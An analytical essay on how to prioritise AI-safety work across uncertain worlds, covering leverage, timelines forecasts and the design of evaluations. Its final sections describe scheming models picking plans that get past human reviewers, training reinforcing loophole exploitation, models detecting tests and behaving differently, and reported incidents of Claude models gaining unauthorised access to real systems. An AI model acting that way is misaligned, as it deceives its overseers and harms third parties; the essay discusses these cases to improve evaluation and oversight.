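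The numbers support Coral. Working on the 5% world was worth choosing because it scores 0.0125, against 0.0089 for the most likely world. If the plan also needs a second, independent assumption with a 5% chance of being true, its score drops to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.0006, and working on the most likely world scores about 14 times higher.

Yudkowsky returned to this problem on April Fools' Day 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was partly a joke, but he meant most of the content. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would still leave it at about zero. People in that position struggle to stay motivated and are tempted to believe in schemes that can't work. He suggested that they measure progress in log odds of survival, where each doubling of the odds counts the same however low they start,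 and think of each gain as helping humanity die with a little more dignity. Log odds rise whenever probability does, so the same plan most improves both. He meant the new measure to change how people feel about small gains, without asking them to pretend that their chances were good.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the strategy but objects that the slogan calls to mind terminally ill patients. Its alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where "outs" are the cards that could still save the game. A player who is losing badly works out which cards those are and plays as if one of them will come, because minimising losses would only delay defeat.

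This sounds a lot like Amber's mistake, but the author tries to separate the two by pointing out that a player who knows the odds doesn't believe the card will come. The author adds that nobody in alignment has a list of outs, so playing to them may mean spending most of the time looking for them. It can also be reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan when the other parts will probably fail. If survival needs three things to go right, someone has to work on each of them. A researcher working on one has to assume the other two succeed because they do in any world where we survive, not because the assumption is comforting.

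One reader of the essay objected that a Magic player knows the deck, while people working on AI don't know all their outs and never will. While pursuing one out, they may ruin others they haven't noticed. For example, someone who thinks buying time is the only hope might try something drastic that makes later cooperation impossible. The reader added that a plan that does great damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Another reader imagined a hundred people each playing to their own outs and often undermining each other's efforts.

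These objections apply most to plans that do harm if their assumption is false. A study of how to detect deception in AI models wastes some time if deception turns out not to matter, but a mistaken campaign against a laboratory that might have cooperated does much more harm. One reader compared the most promising work to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. Such work helps in many possible worlds, without having to guess which one is real.

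### Weighting worlds by their impact

Planners who condition on impact pick out the worlds where effort matters most and forget how unlikely those worlds are. The alternative is to weight by impact. Planners then estimate separately how likely each world is and how much difference effort would make in it, and multiply the two, so an unlikely world keeps its low probability.

Suppose the outcome depends on the public's appetite for regulating AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Effort changes little if the appetite is very low, because any law that passes will be too weak, or if it is very high, because governments will pass good laws anyway. Effort has the most effect at 5 and less on either side, following the slope of a logistic curve with a scale of 1.5 points. Suppose also that lower values are more likely, with a probability density that falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 10.

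The product of plausibility and leverage peaks at a difficulty of about 4.2, whereas someone who conditions on impact will aim at 5 and treat 4 and 6 as equally good alternatives. The range from 4 to 6 has a 20% chance of containing the true difficulty and holds about 35% of the weighted impact. Nearly half of the impact lies below 4 and only about a sixth above 6. A plan that works only between 4 and 6 therefore gives up most of what effort could achieve, mostly in worlds the planner considers quite likely.

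Weighting also makes it possible to compare a plan's benefits with its drawbacks. Another reader of the "outs" essay noted that life differs from a card game, where any win is better than any defeat and a player should try anything that might win. In life, an expensive or painful measure may be worth taking if it lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, but perhaps not if the reduction is 0.02 points. Someone who asks only which plan has the best chance of winning will accept the measure in both cases.

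*Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* offers a simpler rule for a whole field: distribute people across the levels of difficulty in proportion to how likely each level is. This ignores leverage, so the optimist in the table above would assign 85% of researchers to a world where success is practically assured. But the rule is the best choice if returns diminish in a particular way, with each doubling of effort on any level raising the chance of success there by the same amount. Whether to use it therefore depends on how returns diminish.

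### Steps instead of a slope

Alignment may be a problem where partial progress is worth very little. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) compares three kinds of problem. Each extra dollar given to people in extreme poverty does about as much good as the last. A half-built railway is useless, but engineers know roughly what the whole line will cost. Proving Fermat's last theorem was harder to plan than either, because 99 of the 100 steps of a proof are worth far less than all 100, and for more than three centuries nobody knew how much work was left.

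If we knew exactly how much work an all-or-nothing problem needed, the chance of success would jump from 0 to 1 at that amount instead of rising along a smooth curve. Extra effort would change the outcome only if it brought the total up to that threshold.

When we don't know how much work a problem needs, extra work anywhere in the plausible range raises the chance of solving it. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models problems where even the order of magnitude of the work needed is uncertain. It spreads the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between x, the least work that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be needed. The chance that an amount of work z in that range is enough is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), so each doubling of the work within the range adds the same amount to the chance of success.

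Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each factor of 10 in that range equally likely, and the world will supply 10,000 in time. The chance of success is then one third, and another 1,000 researcher-years would add 1.4 percentage points. If the range covered only a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, the same extra work would add 4.1 points. Someone certain that alignment needs 10,500 researcher-years would think the extra work added 100 points, because it would turn certain failure into success.

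People who plan around a single best guess of how hard alignment is can greatly overestimate their own importance, because they may believe that the world is just short of a solution and that one big push will be enough. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that you probably won't make the difference, but the small chance that you will can still justify the work.

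If success comes in steps, the "even-odds world" may be a mixture of worlds where success or failure is already settled, and we can't tell which one we are in, rather than a single world where the outcome is still open. The expected gain from extra work can be the same in both cases, but in the mixture, better information about the difficulty would change the plan completely. A researcher might learn that the threshold is close, and that the next year of work is worth more than all the others, or that the threshold is too far away to reach.

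Even in expectation, the curve isn't always smooth. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that includes a long, predictable stretch of work. If that stretch takes 1,000 units of effort, anything less can't solve the problem, however lucky we are with the rest. Alignment might be like this if developers need years of testing before they can trust any method. Early work would then help only if somebody continued it.

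The logarithmic curve is also much flatter than the logistic one where the chances look worst. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses the logarithmic curve to argue that problems differ less in how solvable they are than people tend to think. In its typical problem, doubling the resources brings a 10% chance of a solution, which is also what a range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 implies. With a problem ten times less tractable, even a thousandfold increase in resources would bring only a 10% chance. According to the essay, humanity would do much better than that on most problems that are solvable at all, including building a colony on Mars.

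On this view, it takes strong evidence to call a world hopeless. To justify her one-in-a-million estimate, Coral would have to know a lot about Mr. Topaz. But the essay allows exceptions, such as problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to attack. Teleportation would be valuable, but physicists don't work on it because they wouldn't know where to start. A reader of the essay noted that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had similarly described the core of the alignment problem as having no promising angle of attack. MIRI's pessimism is therefore compatible with the flatter curve if alignment is one of these exceptions. Researchers who think they have a promising approach have no reason to accept that it is one.

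### Errors about which worlds are hopeless

Tiny differences in the estimated chance of success can change which world to work on when that chance is near either end of the logistic curve. In the example with the 90% and 5% worlds, the likely world had a 1% chance of success. If that chance is 1.5% instead, the likely world scores 0.0133, which is higher than the unlikely one. Nobody can estimate the chance that alignment succeeds to within half a percentage point. Pessimists who dismiss the most likely world as hopeless should first check whether they would make the same decision if its chance of success were 2% or 5%.

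People also disagree about how hard alignment is likely to be. A graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares possible levels of difficulty to other challenges, including the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme, and P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger writes that if we only have to train away misbehaviour we can detect, alignment is about as hard as the steam engine, and he expects us to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo and that little of the evidence so far rules this out. He is more sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

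*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes the reassuring part, arguing that even in the steam-engine world we are not up to the challenge unless governments and AI developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. The two essays can give the same difficulty, d, and still differ on S, because S also depends on p, which depends on how hard people try. Suppose Hubinger gives the easy world a 99% chance of success and his critic gives it 70%. The leverage is then 0.0099 for Hubinger and 0.21 for the critic, about 21 times as much. An optimist who takes the easy world for granted may therefore be neglecting the place where work would do the most good.

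Experience with current models has made some researchers more hopeful, but it doesn't settle whether we are in a world where alignment is easy or hard. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes several of them. Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5% or more. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. If alignment gets much harder only at that point, today's models would behave well in both easy and hard worlds.

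This is a reason to keep some people working on worlds where the outcome seems already decided. Suppose a field puts nearly all its effort into a world that has a 5% probability and even odds of success, and ignores a world that has a 10% probability because nothing seems to work there. If someone then finds a method that gives the second world even odds too, working on it becomes twice as valuable as working on the first. If nobody is looking at the second world, the field may not find the method, or may not notice it in time.

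## Working where effort changes the outcome: how soon powerful AI might come

Worlds also differ in when powerful AI arrives. Many people who work on AI risk plan for it to arrive within about five years. Some think it will, while others doubt it but expect to have more leverage if it does. In early 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, questioned this focus in two pieces.

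### The case for planning around an early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, briefly defended the focus in a reply to the second piece. He put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. His case rests only partly on these large probabilities.

He thinks early worlds offer more leverage, partly because few people are preparing for them, so each additional project counts for more. They are also easier to plan for, because the companies, models and governments involved will look much like today's. Planning for the near future keeps people's thinking practical, which he expects to protect them from some biases. He also considers early worlds more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work matter more where the danger is greater.

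Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI usually stays useful if it comes later. For example, later researchers can improve a method for monitoring today's models. Work aimed at a late arrival is less likely to stay useful if powerful AI comes early, since a ten-year plan to train new researchers achieves little if it arrives in two years.

The argument from danger fails if the early world is too dangerous, because leverage on the logistic curve is highest when the odds are even. If the risk of takeover is 10% in a late world and 40% in an early one, leverage rises from 0.09 to 0.24. But if the risk is 60% in the late world and 95% in the early one, leverage falls from 0.24 to 0.05. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his case depends on how large the risk is.

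One reader doubted that planning for powerful AI to come early does little harm if it comes late. The reader argued that companies such as Anthropic speed up the race by building the most advanced models, which they justify by saying that powerful AI may come soon and that careful people should be in front when it does. Someone answered that Greenblatt's advice has no bearing on the companies, which would race whatever reasons they gave. The first reader replied that people also fund and support these companies in the hope of reducing risk, and that those people do have a choice. This is a good objection to such funding, but it hardly applies to research on monitoring or control.

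### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares leverage in three scenarios without considering how likely each is. In the first, AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. A leading American company probably builds this AI, progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have no binding agreements about AI. In the second, automation comes by the end of 2035. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the third, automation comes by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

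There are two ways to improve the future in this analysis. Let p be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if we avoid one, on a scale from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value is then p × V. If our work raises p by Δp and V by ΔV, the gain is

Δp × V + (p + Δp) × ΔV

Forethought calls the first term takeover impact and the second trajectory impact. Trajectory work includes preventing coups carried out with AI and helping the public reason well. The formula shows that the usual argument for short timelines is incomplete, because it is based only on how much we can reduce the risk (Δp). Preventing a takeover is worth less if the future we save is likely to go badly for some other reason.

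Forethought estimates that V is 30 to 50% higher if AI automates its own research in 2035 than if it does so in 2027. The lower figure comes from a V of 0.27 in the 2035 scenario and 0.21 in the 2027 scenario. With those values, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario gains 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. Gaining as much in the 2027 scenario would require reducing the risk by 0.0027 / 0.21, or about 1.3 points. With the higher figure, it would require about 1.5 points.

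These figures assume the two scenarios are equally likely. If the 2027 scenario is half as likely as the 2035 one, the break-even point doubles to about 2.6 to 3.1 points. If it is twice as likely, 0.65 to 0.77 points are enough.

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can do 30 to 50% more to prevent a takeover in the 2027 scenario, and advises them to focus on shorter timelines. But it thinks funders should plan for scenarios closer to 2035. If powerful AI arrives by 2027, there won't be time to train many new researchers, so it will be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. By 2035, funders could have built up whole organizations. If takeoff is slow, they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research at a human level and are still under human control.

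Waiting also lets resources grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued for the eight years between the first two scenarios, resources would grow to between two and six times their size. But governments and other donors would also have had longer to notice the problem, so each additional dollar might achieve less.

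For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on the longest timelines. An improvement to the future counts only if no takeover happens, and Forethought expects p to be higher in later worlds, because people will know more by then and takeoff will probably be slower. It also gives one reason p might be lower: today's models absorb a good understanding of human values from human writing, and whatever replaces them by 2045 might not. Forethought is unsure whether ΔV is larger or smaller in later worlds, because people who care about AI safety will have better ideas by then but may have lost their close ties with the leading companies.

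### What the 30 to 50% rests on

The two authors, Mia and Will, estimate V in an appendix by each guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. They assume that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from the chance that it turns out close to the best possible, and that any one of four failures would make this very unlikely. Each figure is conditional on avoiding an AI takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

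| Chance of avoiding | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Power only for people with bad values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures to reflect well or to trade with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
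| Product (V) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought gives 0.14 as the product of Mia's four numbers for 2045, but they multiply to 0.157. If we correct this and use unrounded products, the future is worth about 60 to 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one. Forethought gives a range of 55 to 90%.

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. Mia estimates that it is about as likely in 2045 as in 2027, but the main source of risk shifts from the United States to China. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does, which together contribute about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China only a 10% chance of such a lead and thinks extreme concentration would follow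 about half the time, which adds 5 points. For 2045, the United States contributes about 2 points and China 25.

Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the estimates only partly support this. The first row makes the 2035 future 5% more valuable than the 2027 one in Mia's estimates and 8% in Will's. The row about values adds 14% and 22%, and the last row adds 10% and 21%. Some of the difference in the values row also comes from concentrated power, since a hundred people could hold nearly all power without meeting the definition of extreme concentration. Still, most of the 30 to 50% comes from the values row and the last row, which are the hardest to estimate, and Mia calls her figures for them "illegible guesses".

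The two authors concede that on another day they might have found the 2027 future the most valuable. They think remembering to include V matters more than any of the numbers, and that seems right. V differs by a factor of about 1.5 at most between 2027 and 2035, while one person's ability to reduce the risk could easily differ by much more. A machine-learning researcher at a leading laboratory and a first-year university student should reach different conclusions even if they accept the same table.

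The level of V matters more when choosing between the two kinds of work. If p is 80%, raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008 to the expected value. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.0021 if V is 0.21, but only 0.00044 if V is 0.044. On Will's estimates, a small increase in V adds 18 times as much as an equal increase in p, although it may be much harder to achieve. Greenblatt said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the work should go into improving the future and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He didn't accept either claim at the time, but he was very uncertain.

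### Broad timelines

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord from March 2026, argues that most people should hold a broad range of dates rather than a short or long timeline, because informed people disagree so widely that anyone with a narrow range has to assume nearly everyone else is wrong. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

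Even forecasters with a reputation for short timelines have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI, as it stood when Ord wrote, peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AGI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval stretched from 2027 to after 2050. Ord sorts the forecast by American presidential terms:

| When AGI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
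|---|---|
| Current term (until January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but a planner who prepared only for that term would be unprepared 65% of the time. Ord also warns politicians not to use the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

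Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival of powerful AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on one, not just preparing for it. He points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, the leading AI companies may be different, and unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. Plans that depend on today's companies and politicians would then be of little use, and some approaches that look hopeless now might work.

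Slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, are also more valuable if transformative AI comes late. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher and reach readers. He thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. If a book is worth nothing once transformative AI has arrived, the project keeps 80% of the expected value it would have without a deadline. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

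The 80% chance that AI takes longer than five years doesn't settle whether to write the book, because quicker projects may do more good if AI comes early. Suppose a quick project achieves 1 unit of good if AI comes late and 2 units if it comes within five years. With Ord's one in five chance of the latter, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units. A book that helps only if AI comes late would then have to achieve 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units to match it. With the 50% that Greenblatt gives to the next five years, the quick project's expected value is 1.5 units and the book would have to achieve 3. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so some books would meet even the higher threshold. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might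 come.

One reader disputed Ord's claim that people who work on AI risk are already hedging strongly against an early arrival. According to this reader, researchers working on problems other than alignment tend to assume that somebody will have time to apply their work, and they do hardly any research on how to solve these problems if AI comes soon. The reader also thought that too few people were trying to delay powerful AI, which would help most if it were otherwise going to arrive early.

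Another reader objected to Ord's milestones. Ord had offered three examples of a civilisational change: AI that could take over the world, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the pace of technology. These could come years apart. Ord agreed that they were vague, but he needed a date by which plans have to produce results. With a more precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how long before or after it the deadline for solving alignment falls. This is a reasonable defence of using a vague date to plan one's own work, but such a date doesn't help two people who disagree about it, because they may have different events in mind.

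### Whether an early arrival is still improbable

When Greenblatt and Ord wrote, both thought powerful AI was unlikely to arrive by the end of 2027. New evidence, much of it from METR's measurements of time horizons, has since made an arrival by then look more likely. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

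A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in the autumn of 2028. If it doubled only every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach that length in mid-2030.

The trend holds up well. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size moves the forecast by only about four months, so the pace matters much more.

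Individual measurements are noisy. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the January forecast, although METR measured it on a harder set of tasks.

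Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive. It is a weaker objection to the recent trend, because that trend lies well above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of task length.

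The trend is a less certain guide to research, where many tasks have no answer that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If automating AI research depends on this kind of judgment, automation could come well after the time horizon reaches a year.

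Data from inside the companies point the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by only a year and a half at METR's pace. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, the delay could be far longer.

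Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose progress is the main reason for the newest forecasts. The estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR found no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

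Lifland and colleagues nevertheless settled on 2027 for AI that can take over AI research, and most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. An early arrival is no longer an unlikely tail scenario for these forecasters, though someone who still holds Ord's distribution from March can reasonably call it one.

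These differences can reverse Forethought's advice. Someone who gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 30% should work on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover about four or five times as much in that scenario. Someone who gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 10% should choose 2027 even if they can reduce the risk only a third as much. By the second person's estimates, a funder who saves money for 2035 is betting on an improbable world, which makes sense only if the money would do at least three or four times as much to prevent a takeover then.

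Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects any plan that assumes powerful AI will arrive after 2027, and any plan that assumes it will arrive in 2027 and has no fallback if it comes later. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that soon. If he is right, technical work would do little to change the outcome in the 2027 scenario, however probable that scenario is, and the best use of effort there may be to delay AI.

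Lifland and colleagues call for a pause for similar reasons. Forethought's figures don't measure the value of a pause, because they compare worlds where AI happens to arrive at different times. In its 2035 scenario, AI arrives later partly because progress is harder, which also makes takeoff slower. A deliberate pause would not make progress harder. But it would still give researchers time to learn more and governments time to prepare, two of the main advantages Forethought sees in a later arrival.

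## Worst-case assumptions and the design of evaluations

Researchers also assume the worst for reasons other than leverage, several of which Shlegeris lists in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. An opponent may be looking for the weak point in a defence. Most of the possible outcomes may be bad. A method that copes with the hardest case may also cope with easier ones. Many small risks may add up to a large one. Shlegeris also passes on Greenblatt's suggestion that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. These reasons call for different tests of AI systems.

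### Opponents and accidents

Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. If only one harmful plan in a million would get past them, they would almost certainly catch a harmful plan that the AI picked at random. But an AI that can think through ten million such plans, and predict which ones the reviewers will approve, has about ten to choose from. The rarity of these plans doesn't protect the reviewers, because the AI is searching for them. An evaluator facing such an AI has to ask whether the defence has any gap at all.

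Training differs from an opponent in this sense because it adjusts a network to raise its score, not to make it deceive anyone. If one in a million of the networks that training is equally likely to produce is a schemer able to pass every test, the chance of getting a schemer is one in a million. The risk from training therefore depends on how common bad models are.

Ruling out most of the ways that things could go wrong helps much less when an AI can choose among those that remain. If a misaligned AI has ten ways of hiding its goals during testing and its developers block nine, they have gained very little, because the AI will use the tenth. But if training could produce ten kinds of schemer, all equally likely, a better training method that rules out nine of them reduces the risk by 90%.

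Shlegeris's contrast is sound as far as hostility goes, but training does search for a higher score. If the grading has a loophole and the network happens to exploit it once in a million attempts, training reinforces the behaviour, and it may soon be common. We can therefore infer little about the finished model from how rare the behaviour was at the start.

The same problem affects tests for deception. Suppose 10% of finished models are schemers, and a test catches 90% of those and never rejects an honest model. If developers use it only to reject finished models, about 1% of the models that pass are schemers. If they make the test part of the training score, training also rewards schemers for passing it, and a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is honest.

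The number of training runs matters as well. If one run in a thousand produces a dangerous model, a developer doing a single run may reasonably accept the risk. Over 500 independent runs, the chance of at least one dangerous model is 39%.

Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They design methods for sending private messages as if someone were reading all network traffic. Even if this is unrealistically pessimistic, it is useful, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. If no such method exists, the cryptographer learns that privacy needs some other kind of protection. Shlegeris gives a similar example from alignment, where researchers developing a certain training method assume they have no tools for understanding a network's internal workings. They expect to have some, but they want a method that doesn't depend on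 them.

This reasoning works only when the hard case includes the easy ones. Monitoring that stops a clever schemer should also stop a clumsy one, but it may do nothing about the honest but mistaken research that worries Wentworth. The hard case may also have no practical solution, even though the likely case has an easy one. Shlegeris partly accepts this second limit, since he defends pessimistic assumptions only as long as they don't make the problem impossible.

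When many small risks add up, evaluations need to cover many mechanisms. If a hundred unlikely mechanisms, such as Shlegeris's example of a terrorist among the data labellers, each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. Testing for only one mechanism would address about a hundredth of that risk.

A researcher who is checking a hundred small risks can agree with a critic who calls any one of them far-fetched, but a researcher who expects an intelligent opponent should not concede as much. Even a very strange action is the kind to expect if something is selecting for strange actions that get past the defence.

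### How scale makes rare failures certain

Suppose an AI goes through 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. So we can say with 95% confidence that the AI fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n.

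A bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate allows 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure over those uses, a developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of uses.

The true rate may be far lower than this upper bound. But even if it is one in a million, so that the developer has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 tests, users will see about 100 failures in 100 million uses. A behaviour that testers will probably miss can therefore be almost certain to occur after release. If one such failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the most likely future includes a catastrophe, however improbable it is in any one conversation.

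The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the developer wrote 100 questions and reworded them to make 10,000, the evidence may be closer to that from 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a measured rate depends on the denominator. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems, or one per 120 million transcripts.

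All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, which had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. An earlier search found three of the four among about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. That is one in 47,000, a rate about 2,600 times higher.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and run the model without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five.

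These figures come from different models and tasks, so we can't combine them into one rate. Such behaviour would look vanishingly rare if we averaged over everything Anthropic's models do, but fairly typical if we considered only Mythos 5 with a hard hacking task and an open connection. To learn about a rare disaster, an evaluator has to find the situations in which it would no longer be rare.

### Models that recognise tests

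The bound of 3/n also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If the model can distinguish the two, a test record with no failures may be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, but detects 99.9% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Out of 10,000 tests, it fails to detect only 10, and it has a 90% chance of passing all of those. If it does, the developer calculates an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of misbehaviour. That implies at most 30,000 failures in 100 million real uses, when there would be about a million. Only the 10 undetected tests show how the model behaves in real use, and on their own they would give an upper bound of 26%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not fix this, because the model would detect nearly all of the new ones too.

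In a March review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness that it was being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also thought the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

Recognising a test can make behaviour worse as well as better. In the four incidents with the testing partner, the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A model that believes this may do things it would avoid if it knew the computers belonged to real organisations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the US Congress a letter calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. A misconfiguration can explain how the models reached real systems, but not the case at the UK institute,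 where the internet access was intentional.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment. A pass is evidence of deception only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, and 99% of those pass, compared with 95% of honest models. After a pass, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 10.4%. More importantly, a test that both kinds of model nearly always pass gives the evaluator almost no information.

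### Typical behaviour and ceilings

Evaluators who plan for the most likely world and evaluators who plan for a rare disaster want different measurements, even of the same model:

| Question | For the most likely world | For a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Average score on ordinary tasks | The hardest thing it can do with the best available help |
| How does it behave? | How often it misbehaves in ordinary use | The worst behaviour that testers can provoke |
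| What happens at scale? | The record of incidents so far | The failure rate on the most dangerous one in a million requests |

Which column is more useful depends on whether anyone would try to trigger the behaviour. If testers can make a model explain how to build a weapon after 1,000 attempts, a patient terrorist can too. An average over ordinary users will hide this, so the worst behaviour is the right thing to measure. But if only a strange accidental combination of words sets off the behaviour, and nobody has any reason to look for it, its frequency matters more. This applies Shlegeris's distinction between opponents and accidents to users.

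Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, argues that alignment research has borrowed too many habits from the rest of AI, where researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even under pressure, and to limit the worst outcomes. A paper can do only one of these, for instance by looking for dangerous behaviour but reporting only how often it occurs on average.

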